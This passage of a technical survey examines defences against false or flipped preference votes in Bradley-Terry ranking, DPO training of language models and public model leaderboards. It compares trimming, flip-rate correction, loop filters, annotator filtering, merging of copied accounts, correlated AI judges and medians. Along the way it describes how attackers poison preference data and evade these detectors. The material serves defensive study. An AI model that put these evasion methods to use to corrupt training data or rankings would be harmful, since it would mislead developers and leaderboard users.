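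The method provably finds exactly the right outliers if the false votes are large compared with the ordinary noise and the errors they cause don't look too much like errors in the honest votes. Large random comparison graphs usually meet the second condition. The first is harder to meet with plain votes, because an honest upset and a false vote both have the value 1 or −1 and are therefore the same size.

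In their simulations with 16 items, every honest vote followed the true order and a random share of votes was reversed. They measured the chance that a reversed vote looked more suspicious than an honest one. With 1,000 votes, this chance was 98% when 30% of votes were reversed, 90% when 40% were reversed, and 50% when half were reversed, which is no better than guessing. With 5,000 votes, it was 98% when 40% were reversed. These are good results, but the test was easy because the honest votes contained no upsets and the reversed votes did not work together to promote any item.

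### Correcting for a known flip rate

A third approach leaves every vote in place and changes the loss to allow for a known share of errors. It has become common in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each vote flips independently with a known probability ε below one half. If L(vote) is the ordinary loss, −ln of the fitted probability of the recorded result, their corrected loss is

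[ (1 − ε) L(vote) − ε L(reversed vote) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals the loss on the true votes. Each vote flips with probability ε, so in the average the terms for the reversed vote cancel and the true vote's loss is multiplied by (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε removes this factor.

The corrected loss equals the ordinary loss minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times the gap in favour of the recorded winner. This gives every vote, true or false, an extra push of the same size towards its recorded winner, so the correction does not make false votes less influential. The extra push is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4, whereas the push from the ordinary loss never exceeds 1. The method relies on true votes being more common, so that the extra pushes go the right way on average.

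With two items, the corrected fit turns an observed share Y into (Y − ε)/(1 − 2ε), the same formula that Suh and colleagues use for voters who answer in reverse. In the thirteen-annotator example, a flip rate ε of 0.1 would move the gap from −0.154 to −0.193. An older variant, conservative DPO, adds the loss on the reversed vote instead of subtracting it. This draws every share towards one half and would give a gap of −0.123 in the same example. For any ε below one half, neither method changes which item is ahead.

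The correction can work very well against random errors. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of which they had flipped at random. A separate sentiment model supplied the true preferences and scored the reviews. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and the corrected version 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean data. When they trained a reward model first and then used reinforcement learning, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

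Outside such experiments nobody knows the flip rate, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation. At a flip rate of ε, the corrected method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates error rates for five public data sets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a trained model's predictions. The estimates range from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, a set of human preferences collected from Reddit. Taken literally, 39% would multiply the data required by about 20, and 48% by several hundred. But a flagged label is not necessarily an error, because people may disagree sincerely and some choices are hard to predict.

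### How much a single vote can reveal

Better algorithms cannot fully solve these problems, because one vote contains little information about whether it is false. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, work out the limit. Suppose the true gap between two items is d, and a vote is equally likely to be genuine or reversed. The best possible test calls a vote for the weaker item reversed and a vote for the stronger one genuine. It is wrong whenever the voter's true preference was an upset, which happens with probability

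1/(1 + e^|d|).

The test would be wrong one third of the time for A and B, even with perfect knowledge of the scores. It would be wrong 43% of the time for the first and fiftieth models on Arena, which are 50 Elo points apart, a score gap of 0.29. If the gap were 4, it would be wrong 1.8% of the time.

Identifying every reversed vote in a large data set is much harder, because a single mistake among n votes counts as failure. Luo and colleagues show that the score gaps must then be of the order of ln n. For the 57,477 Arena votes that Huang and colleagues studied, ln n is about 11, or 1,900 Elo points. Trimming can therefore catch blatant errors, such as a vote for nonsense over a correct answer, but it has little chance of identifying false votes between close competitors, which are the usual targets of an attacker who wants to move a model up a leaderboard.

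### Filtering loops of comparisons

Many votes on a pair are more informative than one if the result can be predicted from other pairs. Agarwal and colleagues use such predictions to find corrupted pairs. The odds around a loop of compared pairs should multiply to 1. If they don't, the odds for at least one pair are wrong, but the product doesn't show which.

To see how several loops can identify the edge, suppose we add C and D, both exactly as good as B, to the small example. Each of the nine honest annotators votes ten times on each of the six pairs. Their votes match the true odds, so A beats every other item 60–30 and the remaining pairs tie 45–45. The attacker's four accounts add forty votes, all for B over A, which changes that pair to 60–70.

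The odds around the loop from A to B to C and back multiply to 60/70 × 1 × 1/2 = 3/7. The loop through A, B and D also gives 3/7, while the loops A–C–D and B–C–D still give 1. The two inconsistent loops share only the edge between A and B, so removing that edge is the smallest change that resolves both contradictions. The other five pairs then put A ahead of B by 0.693, the honest gap. A fit to all the votes would put A ahead by only 0.18. With three items, there would be only one loop, and removing any of its edges would restore consistency.

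Agarwal and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for large random graphs:

1. List the inconsistent loops up to a certain length. Because observed shares vary by chance, a loop counts as inconsistent only if its product differs from 1 by more than a set margin.
2. Give each edge a suspicion between 0 and 1. A linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, finds the smallest total suspicion for which every inconsistent loop has at least 1. It also limits the total on the edges of each item.
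3. Delete every edge whose suspicion is above a threshold.
4. Score the items with a spectral method on the edges that remain.

The threshold is low enough that a loop of surviving edges cannot have a total suspicion of 1, so every inconsistent loop on the list loses at least one edge. The limit for each item stops the filter from deleting more than 4% of any item's edges, which leaves enough honest edges to join any two items by a short path. If a badly corrupted edge also survived, it would form an inconsistent loop with such a path, which is impossible. The filter therefore removes every badly corrupted edge, although it may also remove some honest ones. With L votes on each pair, the final error shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, as it does without an attack.

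The guarantee holds only if the attacker corrupts at most a fraction log(np)/(125 log n) of each item's edges, where n is the number of items and np is the average number of opponents per item. This fraction is at most 1/125, or 0.8%, even if every item is compared with every other. With fewer than 125 items, the guarantee therefore doesn't cover even one corrupted edge.

The filter did much better than this in experiments. Agarwal and colleagues simulated 50 items with about eight opponents each and roughly 1,600 votes per pair. They corrupted between 5% and 25% of the edges of half the items to promote or demote that half as a group. The filter's error barely changed until the corruption became severe, while the errors of maximum likelihood and the spectral method rose steadily. The results were similar when they added false comparisons to rankings of 16 kinds of sushi and to ballots from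 an Irish election with 12 candidates.

### Attacks that leave no contradiction

The attacker in the four-item example can defeat the filter by casting more false votes. Suppose the four accounts also add sixty votes for B against C, making that pair 105–45. The loop A–B–C is now consistent, since 60/70 × 105/45 × 1/2 = 1. The contradictions are in the loops A–B–D and B–C–D, which share only the edge between B and D. Deleting this honest edge removes every contradiction, and deleting the two false edges instead would incur twice the penalty. The filter therefore deletes the honest edge, which puts B ahead of A by 0.154. The pooled fit keeps that edge and leaves A and B almost exactly level.

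If the accounts also raise B's odds against D by the same factor, no contradiction remains and the filter deletes nothing. False edges must therefore be a minority across every cut, and every method needs this condition. Consistency is evidence of honesty only if honest comparisons are hard to outnumber. In this example, the attacker needed 100 false votes among 640, or 16%, to make an honest pair look corrupted.

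The filter deletes whole pairs, so it also does little against false accounts that vote on nearly every pair. Grouping the votes by account would help in that case, but the filter does not use account labels.

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) looks for corrupted pairs in a table with one row and one column for each answer, where each cell holds the log odds that the row's answer beats the column's. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the cell for i and j is the difference between the two answers' scores, s_i − s_j. The table therefore has rank two, which means that every row is a combination of the same two rows. False results add errors to a few cells, so the method uses robust principal component analysis to separate the table into a low-rank part and a sparse part containing the errors. Another version also fills in missing comparisons. Developers can then train a language model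 on the repaired preferences with any standard method.

The proof requires fewer than n/(512μ²r) corrupted cells in each row, where n is the number of answers, r is the rank, and μ, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the table's structure is spread over its rows. With r = 2, this limit is at most n/1,024. Nguyen and colleagues emphasise that the limit grows in proportion to n, but it allows even one corrupted cell per row only when n exceeds 1,024. Like the loop filter, the method cannot detect an attacker who raises all of B's log odds by the same amount, because the result is another table of rank two, with no sparse errors to find.

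### Weighting single votes in language-model training

Most answers in preference data for language models appear in only one comparison, so there are hardly any loops to check. Votes can contradict one another only because the model uses the same parameters to score all answers. If it learns from most comparisons that people prefer correct code, for example, a vote for broken code will fit badly.

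Luo and colleagues use this to estimate a reliability w between 0 and 1 for every vote. If p is the model's probability of the recorded result, they replace it by

w p + (1 − w)(1 − p).

This is Crowd-BT's formula with one reliability weight per vote instead of one per annotator. With so many free weights, the model could fit almost any set of votes, so the method penalizes lowering a weight below 1. The penalty stops rising once the weight is low enough, and the weight of a vote that the model strongly contradicts can fall to w = 0, which reverses the vote. Training starts with ordinary DPO and then alternates between updating the weights and the model. Votes that agree with the current model always keep their full weight.

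Luo and colleagues prove that the method finds the right direction of preference and identifies the flipped votes whose gap exceeds a certain size, even if a fixed share of all votes is flipped. The proof covers models that are linear in a fixed set of features, where typical gaps grow faster than ln n, and assumes that the first DPO fit already points in nearly the right direction. That assumption is plausible when errors are random, but they note that a minority of flips tied to particular features can break it. The assumption fails in the thirteen-annotator example, where the first fit favours B, so only votes for A contradict the fit and can lose weight.

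Their simulations included a trimmed fit of the kind described earlier. With random flips, the average relative error was 0.632 for ordinary DPO, 0.410 for trimming, 0.406 for the flip-rate correction and 0.381 for the new method. Trimming was about as good as the new method at finding obvious errors. When flips occurred only where the true odds were at least 33 to 1, trimming found 94% of them and wrongly flagged 0.4% of honest votes, while the new method found 95% and wrongly flagged 0.8%.

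Luo and colleagues also trained a small language model on about 20,000 comparisons and measured how often a reward model preferred its answers to those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. As the share of randomly flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 46% to 35%, while the new method's rose slightly, from 53% to 55%. Much of the new method's advantage probably comes from something other than finding the flipped labels, such as less overfitting to doubtful comparisons. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the others. PLC-DPO, a competing method, had nearly the same win rates, although it was no more likely to correct a flipped label than an unflipped one. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped. The proof also doesn't cover the settings used for the language model.

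Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, trains a reward model on individual ratings instead of pairwise votes. It compares each rating with the model's predictions for answers of similar meaning, and trims a chosen share of the data where the two disagree most. This should help with isolated mistakes, but if an attacker gave the same false rating to many similar answers, those ratings would support one another.

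### Trimming by possible damage

All the trimming methods so far use the recorded results to decide which votes look suspicious, so attackers can influence that decision. The method in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) avoids this by choosing what to remove without using the results. It assumes that the attacker sees the data and flips up to K of N comparisons, perhaps to steer the model towards a chosen target. The defender knows an upper limit on K but has no trusted labels.

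The defence, Trim-K, builds on the same team's earlier finding that, in log-linear models, flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, equal to β times the distance between the features of the two answers, whichever answer won. Trim-K computes this shift for every comparison, removes the K comparisons with the largest shifts and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps those comparisons but reduces their weights, and neither version tries to identify false labels.

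Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the impacts in decreasing order. Yang and colleagues prove that, whichever K labels the attacker flips, the gradient after trimming differs from the gradient on the full clean data by at most

(K s_(K+1) + s₁ + … + s_K)/N + K s_(K+1)/(N − K).

The first term covers the information lost by removing comparisons, and the second covers the flips that may remain. Under further assumptions, the bound also limits how far the trained model can move. But it does not show that trimming helps, because without any defence, K flips shift the gradient by at most (s₁ + … + s_K)/N, which is smaller than the first term alone. Trimming can still do better in practice if the information lost is much less than its worst case, and Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank methods.

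They tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons from SHP, using a log-linear model with 384 features instead of a full language model. The attacker flipped 30% of the labels, and the defender knew the exact number. They compared the resulting model with one trained on clean data using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest impacts, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the best case for the method, because it removes exactly the labels that the attacker flipped.

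Trimming helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular target model. With a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118. Yang and colleagues also found that when the attacker flips fewer labels, the information lost to trimming and the penalty can do more harm than the attack.

The method gives no basis for choosing which votes to remove from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with a separate score for each item. Every comparison involves one item with a coefficient of 1 and another with −1, so every vote has the same potential impact. Choosing forty of the 130 votes to remove in the thirteen-annotator example would then be random. On average, this would leave about 42 votes for A and 48 for B, with the gap still at −0.154.

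## Removing suspicious annotators and merging copies

A single vote for B is weak evidence about the person who cast it, but ten votes for B out of ten are informative. If votes have account labels, a method can examine each account's votes together, then discard accounts that look dishonest or count accounts that look like copies as one.

### Byzantine Spectral Ranking

Datar and colleagues built their method, Byzantine Spectral Ranking, on Rank Centrality, a form of the spectral estimator that scores items with a random walk. From item i, the walk moves to a neighbour j with probability

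(share of votes that j won against i) / d_max,

where d_max is the largest number of neighbours that any item has. Otherwise the walk stays at i. With the nine honest annotators' votes, the walk moves from A to B with probability 1/3 and from B to A with probability 2/3. It therefore spends twice as much time at A, so A's estimated strength is twice B's and the gap is again 0.693. Adding the attacker's forty votes changes the gap to −0.154, just as in the pooled fit.

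Byzantine Spectral Ranking filters the votes before the walk starts. It requires a particular design, in which k randomly chosen annotators each compare an item with all its neighbours. For every item, the filter then works as follows:

1. Choose a pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each neighbour.
2. For each annotator, count 1 for every comparison the item won and 0 for every one it lost, and add these numbers up with the chosen signs.
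3. Take the median of the k sums as the reference point.
4. Mark every annotator whose sum lies further than a set distance from the median.
5. If the number of marked annotators reaches a set limit, discard their answers about this item.
6. Repeat for every possible pattern of signs.

With only plus signs, an annotator's sum is the item's number of wins. To fit the thirteen-annotator example to this design, suppose that each annotator compares A once with each of ten items that are all as good as B. The honest annotators' sums are 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and the attacker's four accounts each have a sum of 0. The median of all thirteen sums is 6. The honest sums are at most 2 away from it and the attacker's are 6 away, so any cutoff between 2 and 6 separates them. Discarding the four accounts restores the honest totals of 60–30.

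The other sign patterns catch accounts whose totals look normal. For example, an account could vote for A against five of the ten items and against A on the other five. Its total of 5 wins is normal, but with plus signs on the five items where it voted for A and minus signs on the rest, its sum is 5, while honest annotators' sums average zero.

The median is a safe reference because honest annotators are a majority and nearly all their sums lie close to the expected value. The other annotators can't move the median outside the range of the honest majority's sums, however they vote. If the reference were an average, a large enough group of false accounts could pull it towards their own sums.

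The limit in step 5 prevents the filter from reacting to the few honest annotators who are far from the median by chance. It also spares small groups of liars. Datar and colleagues consider this an advantage because they aim to protect the random walk, not to identify every dishonest annotator, and an annotator who does little harm on one item may cast useful votes on others.

### What the guarantee requires

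If a fixed share of annotators always vote for the weaker item, the error of ordinary Rank Centrality can stay above a fixed level however many items there are. With the filter, Datar and colleagues prove that on a sufficiently dense random comparison graph, the relative error in the strengths is, with high probability, at most

480 b^(5/2) × the larger of d_max/k and √(ln k / d_min),

where b is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest and d_min is the smallest number of neighbours. The term d_max/k covers false annotators who escape because too few of them are marked. The other term covers false votes that keep an annotator's sums close enough to the median.

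False annotators can make up at most a share (1 − ε)/2 for some ε > 0, which allows any share below one half, but each item needs at least 18 d_max/ε² annotators. At the attacker's 31% share in the small example, this is about 122 annotators for each neighbour an item has.

Checking every sign pattern also takes too long, since an item with d neighbours has 2^d patterns. The faster variant splits each item's neighbours into groups of about log₂ n, where n is the number of items, and filters each group separately. With 200 items, an item with 106 neighbours has fourteen groups, with at most 256 patterns each. The running time grows only with n², but the error bound shrinks very slowly, in proportion to √(ln ln n / ln n) when there are enough annotators.

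Datar and colleagues point out that the bound also gives no information about data sets of realistic size. The distance their proof uses in step 4 is smaller than the largest possible sum only if there are more than about 10²¹ items. With fewer items, the filter never removes anybody, so the method is the same as Rank Centrality. In the thirteen-annotator example, the proof's formula gives a distance of 17.9, although no two sums of ten answers can differ by more than 10.

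The experiments therefore used a distance of 1 + √g, where g is the number of neighbours in the group, and usually a limit of 5% of the annotators. In the small example, this distance is 4.2. With only plus signs, it separates the four unanimous accounts from all nine honest annotators.

### Results on simulated items and sushi

In the main simulation, 200 items had about 106 neighbours each, and each pair of neighbours received 100 votes. When about 30% of annotators always voted for the weaker item, the ranking from ordinary Rank Centrality was almost uncorrelated with the true ranking. The fast filter did better than Rank Centrality against all four attacks that Datar and colleagues tried. It did worst when all false annotators voted according to the same random order, but even then its error in the strengths was about half that of Rank Centrality.

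Datar and colleagues also tested the filter on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with each ranking turned into 45 pairwise votes. They treated ordinary Rank Centrality's scores on the clean data as the truth, which favoured Rank Centrality. The filter still had a lower error than Rank Centrality for most attacks and most shares of false annotators. The rankings themselves improved only a little, which Datar and colleagues attribute to five of the ten kinds being almost equally popular.

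These results suggest that the idea works at ordinary sizes, but the proof does not cover the adjusted thresholds, and none of the attacks was adapted to them. The design is also hard to arrange. Datar and colleagues used complete rankings because most data sets lack annotator labels and do not include one person's comparisons of an item with all its neighbours.

### Testing an account's voting record

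On a public leaderboard, visitors vote on whatever pairs the site shows them. An operator can still check whether an account's votes resemble those of ordinary visitors. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the team from Google and four universities proposes a test that estimates from past data how probable each vote would be for an honest visitor. For an account with votes x₁, …, x_n, it computes

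T = −2 Σ ln P(x_i),

which is large when the votes are improbable. The operator simulates many honest accounts with the same number of votes, and flags the real account if fewer than 1% of the simulated ones have a T at least as large.

If the operator knows that honest annotators choose A two times out of three, the test flags all four of the attacker's accounts and none of the honest ones. It can't flag an account with fewer than five votes, because an honest annotator would choose B four times in a row slightly more than 1% of the time. Many accounts have fewer votes than that. The 2023 Arena votes that Liu and colleagues used to test am-ELO averaged fewer than three per internet address.

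The test fails if the past data already contain the attack. Across all 130 votes, B is the slight favourite, so an account that always chooses B has the smallest possible T. The test then flags nobody. More generally, it never flags an account that always votes for the favourite, even though no honest person votes that consistently.

In the team's simulations, the test detected an attacker who promoted one model and voted at random whenever that model was absent, but not one who followed the public ranking in those comparisons. The team proposes adding random noise to the published scores. An attacker who copies the noisy ranking then votes slightly differently from honest visitors, who judge the answers themselves. More noise makes detection easier but makes the leaderboard less accurate for everyone. If each visitor saw different noise, an attacker with many accounts could average it out.

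Min and colleagues tested three defences against their simulated attacks. One detects long runs of identical responses. An attacker who votes only when the chosen model appears produces such runs by abstaining in nearly all other comparisons. Discarding an account's next 200 votes after a run removed about 80% of the attack's gain in rank, even when only runs of at least 100 responses counted. But the attacker can break up the runs with a few random votes.

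The likelihood test detected one of the two stronger attacks, which use every comparison to help the chosen model. When the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, the detection rate for that attack fell to 20%, but the attack lost less than 15% of its gain. The other was hard to detect even without such changes.

Since an attacker can also spread votes over many accounts, Min and colleagues tried a filter that discards votes for unlikely winners, regardless of which account cast them. The strictest setting discarded every vote in which a model with more than a 70% chance of winning had lost. The stronger attacks still raised the chosen model by six or seven places on average, compared with nine or ten under the mildest setting. Like other ways of trimming unlikely votes, the strict setting exaggerates the lead of strong models over weak ones.

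### Merging copies

Copied votes can be individually plausible, so testing each account alone may miss them. Finding copies requires comparing accounts with one another. Two honest annotators who each independently choose the better item two times out of three agree on about 56% (5/9) of their shared comparisons. Exact copies agree on all of them, and near-copies on almost all.

This evidence is more reliable when two accounts share more comparisons. Two such honest annotators agree on all ten shared comparisons with probability 0.28%. Since 1,000 accounts form nearly 500,000 pairs, about 1,400 honest pairs would match perfectly by chance. With thirty shared comparisons, the expected number of chance matches drops to about 0.01. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the questions are easy. Two annotators who are each right 95% of the time agree on ten out of ten in 37% of cases. Agreement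 on unpopular choices is therefore a better signal, because independent annotators seldom make the same unpopular choice.

An operator can then link every two accounts that agree suspiciously often and treat each connected group as a cluster. Each cluster C receives the weight of one annotator:

ℓ(s) = Σ over clusters C of (1/|C|) Σ over accounts a in C of ℓ_a(s),

where |C| is the number of accounts in the cluster and ℓ_a is the log-likelihood of account a's votes.

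In the thirteen-annotator example, merging the attacker's four accounts reduces their forty votes to the weight of ten. The totals become 60–40, and A leads by ln(60/40) = 0.405. The gap does not return to 0.693 because the attacker keeps the influence of one annotator. Merging exactly reverses the effect of accidental copies. For example, if the data contain four extra copies of the annotator who chose A eight times out of ten, merging all five accounts restores 60–30.

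Merging also does less harm than removal when the suspicion is wrong. If the four accounts belong to four people who sincerely prefer B, merging still counts them as one annotator, while removal discards their preferences entirely.

### Mistaken merges and disguised copies

Annotators who agree because they are right look much like copies, and merging them by mistake can still do serious damage. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so low that the eight honest annotators who favoured A form one cluster. They then count as one annotator, as do the four accounts that favoured B. The weighted totals are about 11.9 for A and 18.1 for B, a gap of −0.423, which is worse than with no defence.

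Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, measured a similar trade-off in markets for training data, where a seller who submits copies under several names may be paid several times for the same data. In their simulation, copying with false names raised a seller's total payment to 1.74 times what the seller would have earned honestly. Valuing clusters of similar data instead of accounts lowered this to 0.96 times. But when they introduced 40% of the possible mistaken merges and split each cluster's payment equally among its accounts, the attacker received 2.46 times the honest amount. When they instead left real copies unmerged, at the highest rate they tested, the attacker received only 1.13 times the honest amount.

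Equal sharing and weighted votes both reward an attacker whose false accounts end up in a cluster with an honest one. An attacker with four accounts could copy an honest person's votes on every pair except the one under attack. If the operator merges all five accounts, the attacker controls four-fifths of the cluster's weight on that pair.

Burnat and Davidson also found that no single threshold suited all data. A similarity threshold of 0.90 or higher stopped the attack for images, but for news articles 0.90 or lower worked and 0.95 failed. Low thresholds can link accounts in a chain, each resembling the next, until one cluster contains nearly everybody.

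Their defence did nothing when a seller split distinct data across several accounts, because no two accounts had similar content. An attacker can do the same with votes by having no two accounts judge the same comparison. On leaderboards this happens without effort, since visitors write their own prompts.

Attackers can also add noise to their votes. If each of the four accounts independently chooses B two times out of three, they agree with one another 56% of the time, exactly as often as honest annotators do, so the operator has no reason to merge them. A's average lead then falls to 0.258, lower than the 0.405 that remains after merging unanimous copies. But A still leads on average, whereas the unanimous accounts put B ahead in the pooled fit. With many more votes, the accounts' shared preference for B would become visible, but any group of sincere people with the same taste would show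 the same preference.

### AI judges that share mistakes

Duplication can also arise when developers use AI models as judges. Two judges that share a base model, training data or a prompt may make the same mistakes. The usual measure is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random seed. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Even these judges are far from exact copies, so a threshold designed to catch copied accounts would miss them.

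Merging judges from the same model family removes only part of the problem, because judges from different families are also correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, reports an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a smaller difference, with correlations of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. That study tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 human annotators as the reference. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

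Kohli estimates that the nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Keeping only the best judge from each family made the remaining judges slightly more alike, because the best judges failed on the same difficult questions.

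More capable judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2, where the three averaged 92% accuracy. Errors in the reference answers could explain part of this correlation. If 3% of those answers were wrong, even independent judges who were truly right 95% of the time would appear to have a correlation of about 0.33. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because language models supplied some of its reference answers. But Hossain and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.60 among the same judges on a different data set, PKU-SafeRLHF.

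When judges are partly correlated, their weights should be partly reduced. Suppose three judges are equally accurate, two of them have a correlation of 0.56, and the third is independent of both. The most precise weighted average gives the independent judge a weight of 1 and the other two 0.64 each. Merging those two would give them 0.5 each, and ordinary voting would give them 1 each. But with many judges, small errors in the estimated correlations can change the weights a lot. Kohli found that such weights improved on a majority vote on one data set and did worse on another, even though he used the correct answers to estimate them.

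Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they used correlations to choose which of the judges' majority verdicts to keep. In one simulation, a group of judges that tended to favour answers by position supported the wrong answer together. Ranking verdicts by their support from outside that group, rather than by total support, raised the accuracy of the kept verdicts by 2 to 5 percentage points. A general discount for correlated judges did not help, and it lowered accuracy by 3 points when the errors were most common. On eight real data sets about factual accuracy, neither rule did better than a plain majority vote.

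## Medians and trimmed means of per-annotator scores

Removing or merging accounts requires deciding which ones look suspicious, and a mistaken decision can make the result worse than having no defence. Medians avoid this decision. The operator fits a separate set of scores to each account's votes and then combines these sets, so each account counts once, however many votes it has cast. The pooled fit instead adds up the votes before fitting any scores.

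### One score per account

In the thirteen-annotator example, each account's score is the gap between A and B that fits its own ten votes. If A won w of them, the score, with half a vote added to each side to keep it finite, is

ln( (w + ½) / (10 − w + ½) ).

Of the nine honest annotators, one then has a score of 0, three have 0.368, three have 0.762 and two have 1.224. Each of the attacker's accounts has a score of −3.045.

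The simplest way to combine the scores is to take their mean. The median is the middle score, or the point halfway between the two middle scores if the number of accounts is even. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of scores from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. It drops scores from both ends because the operator doesn't know whether an attacker will try to raise or lower the result. The table shows the gap as the number of accounts that always choose B increases, with four scores trimmed from each end.

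| Attacking accounts | Pooled fit | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.649 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.182 | −0.023 | 0.499 | 0.368 |
| 4 | −0.154 | −0.488 | 0.373 | 0.368 |
| 5 | −0.288 | −0.670 | −0.197 | 0.368 |
| 8 | −0.606 | −1.089 | −1.146 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.693 | −1.198 | −1.336 | −1.522 |

Counting each account once, as the mean does, is not enough by itself. Two attacking accounts put B ahead in the mean, while it takes three to tie the pooled fit. An account that always votes the same way has an extreme score, and the mean gives that score full weight. The trimmed mean resists the attack as long as there are no more attackers than scores dropped from each end, and fails with the fifth attacker. The median favors A with up to seven attackers, is zero with eight, and is negative with nine.

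The median reduces the attackers' influence but does not eliminate it. Four attackers give the lowest four of the thirteen scores, so the median is the third-lowest honest score instead of the fifth-lowest. As in Byzantine Spectral Ranking, a minority of attackers cannot move the median outside the range of honest scores, but that range may be wide.

The median does not depend on how extreme an attacker's score is. If the only attacker is an account with forty votes for B, its score is −4.39 and the median is still 0.565, whereas the pooled fit would put B ahead. This also helps attackers hide, because four accounts that chose B only six times out of ten would lower the median exactly as much as four that always chose B, and they would be much harder to detect.

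Accidental copies also distort the median less than the pooled estimate. Adding four copies of the annotator who chose A eight times out of ten raises the pooled gap from 0.693 to 0.884, while the median stays at 0.762. The median still counts the original and its copies as five accounts, and its stability here is partly luck, because three honest annotators happen to share the middle score.

### Several items

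When there are more than two items, each account has a list of scores. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean combine the accounts' scores for each item separately. But an account's votes determine only the gaps between its scores, so the operator has to choose a zero point, and this choice can change the winner.

Suppose one annotator scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, a second scores them at 0, 2 and 1, and a third at 1, 0 and 2. Each annotator's scores sum to the same total, and all three items tie with a median of 1. Shifting each annotator's scores so that A is at zero puts C first. Setting B to zero instead puts A first, and setting C to zero puts B first. The pooled fit gives the same gaps between items under any of these conventions. This example is extreme because the three annotators' preferences form a cycle, but an operator should still choose the convention before seeing the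 results.

The geometric median treats each account's list of scores as a point and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all those points. With a single gap, it is the ordinary median. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, describe it as a balance of forces, where each account pulls the result towards its own scores with the same force, regardless of distance, until the forces cancel. An account that moves its scores directly away from the geometric median therefore has no effect on it, as *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) points out. A colluding minority cannot pull the result arbitrarily far.

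### Honest annotators with a reason to lie

Annotators who are not adversarial may also misreport their preferences to bring the result closer to what they want. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

The median of a single gap has this property when the number of annotators is odd. Suppose an annotator's true score is above the median. Reporting a different score above the median changes nothing, and reporting one below it can only move the median further from the true score. With an even number of annotators, the property fails if the median is taken as the midpoint of the two middle scores. If two annotators have true scores of 0 and 1, the midpoint is 0.5, but the first annotator can move it to 0 by reporting −1. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe Hervé Moulin's 1980 solution, which adds an imaginary voter to make the number odd.

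With several items, the coordinate-wise median remains strategyproof for annotators who want the result as close as possible to their own scores, because each coordinate is a separate median. The geometric median is not strategyproof. In an example with three voters, one of them very far away, a voter who reports honestly can get a result up to 15% further from their target than if they had chosen the best lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the possible gain from lying can be arbitrarily large for other arrangements of voters.

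A voter gains most when the others disagree strongly about one matter and hardly at all about anything else. The voter then does best by reporting scores closer to that main line of disagreement. If everyone does this, the vote depends only on the most divisive question. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think such strong incentives are unlikely in practice, since large gains require a very particular target. They also show that the gain is limited when there are many voters whose scores are drawn independently from one smooth distribution.

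### One dishonest annotator in preference training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who want to influence the trained model itself. Each annotator's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as length or politeness, and the weights differ between annotators. Each annotator votes on n given comparisons according to the Bradley-Terry model. The developer uses the votes to choose a policy, a rule for answering prompts, and wants to maximise welfare, the average of the annotators' rewards.

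Annotators can lie by voting according to false weights. The method is strategyproof if no false weights give an annotator a higher expected reward than the true ones, however the others vote. It is ε-strategyproof if lying can raise the expected reward by at most ε. Kleine Buening and colleagues do not let annotators change individual votes afterwards, because an annotator could then gain just by correcting votes that had come out wrong by chance.

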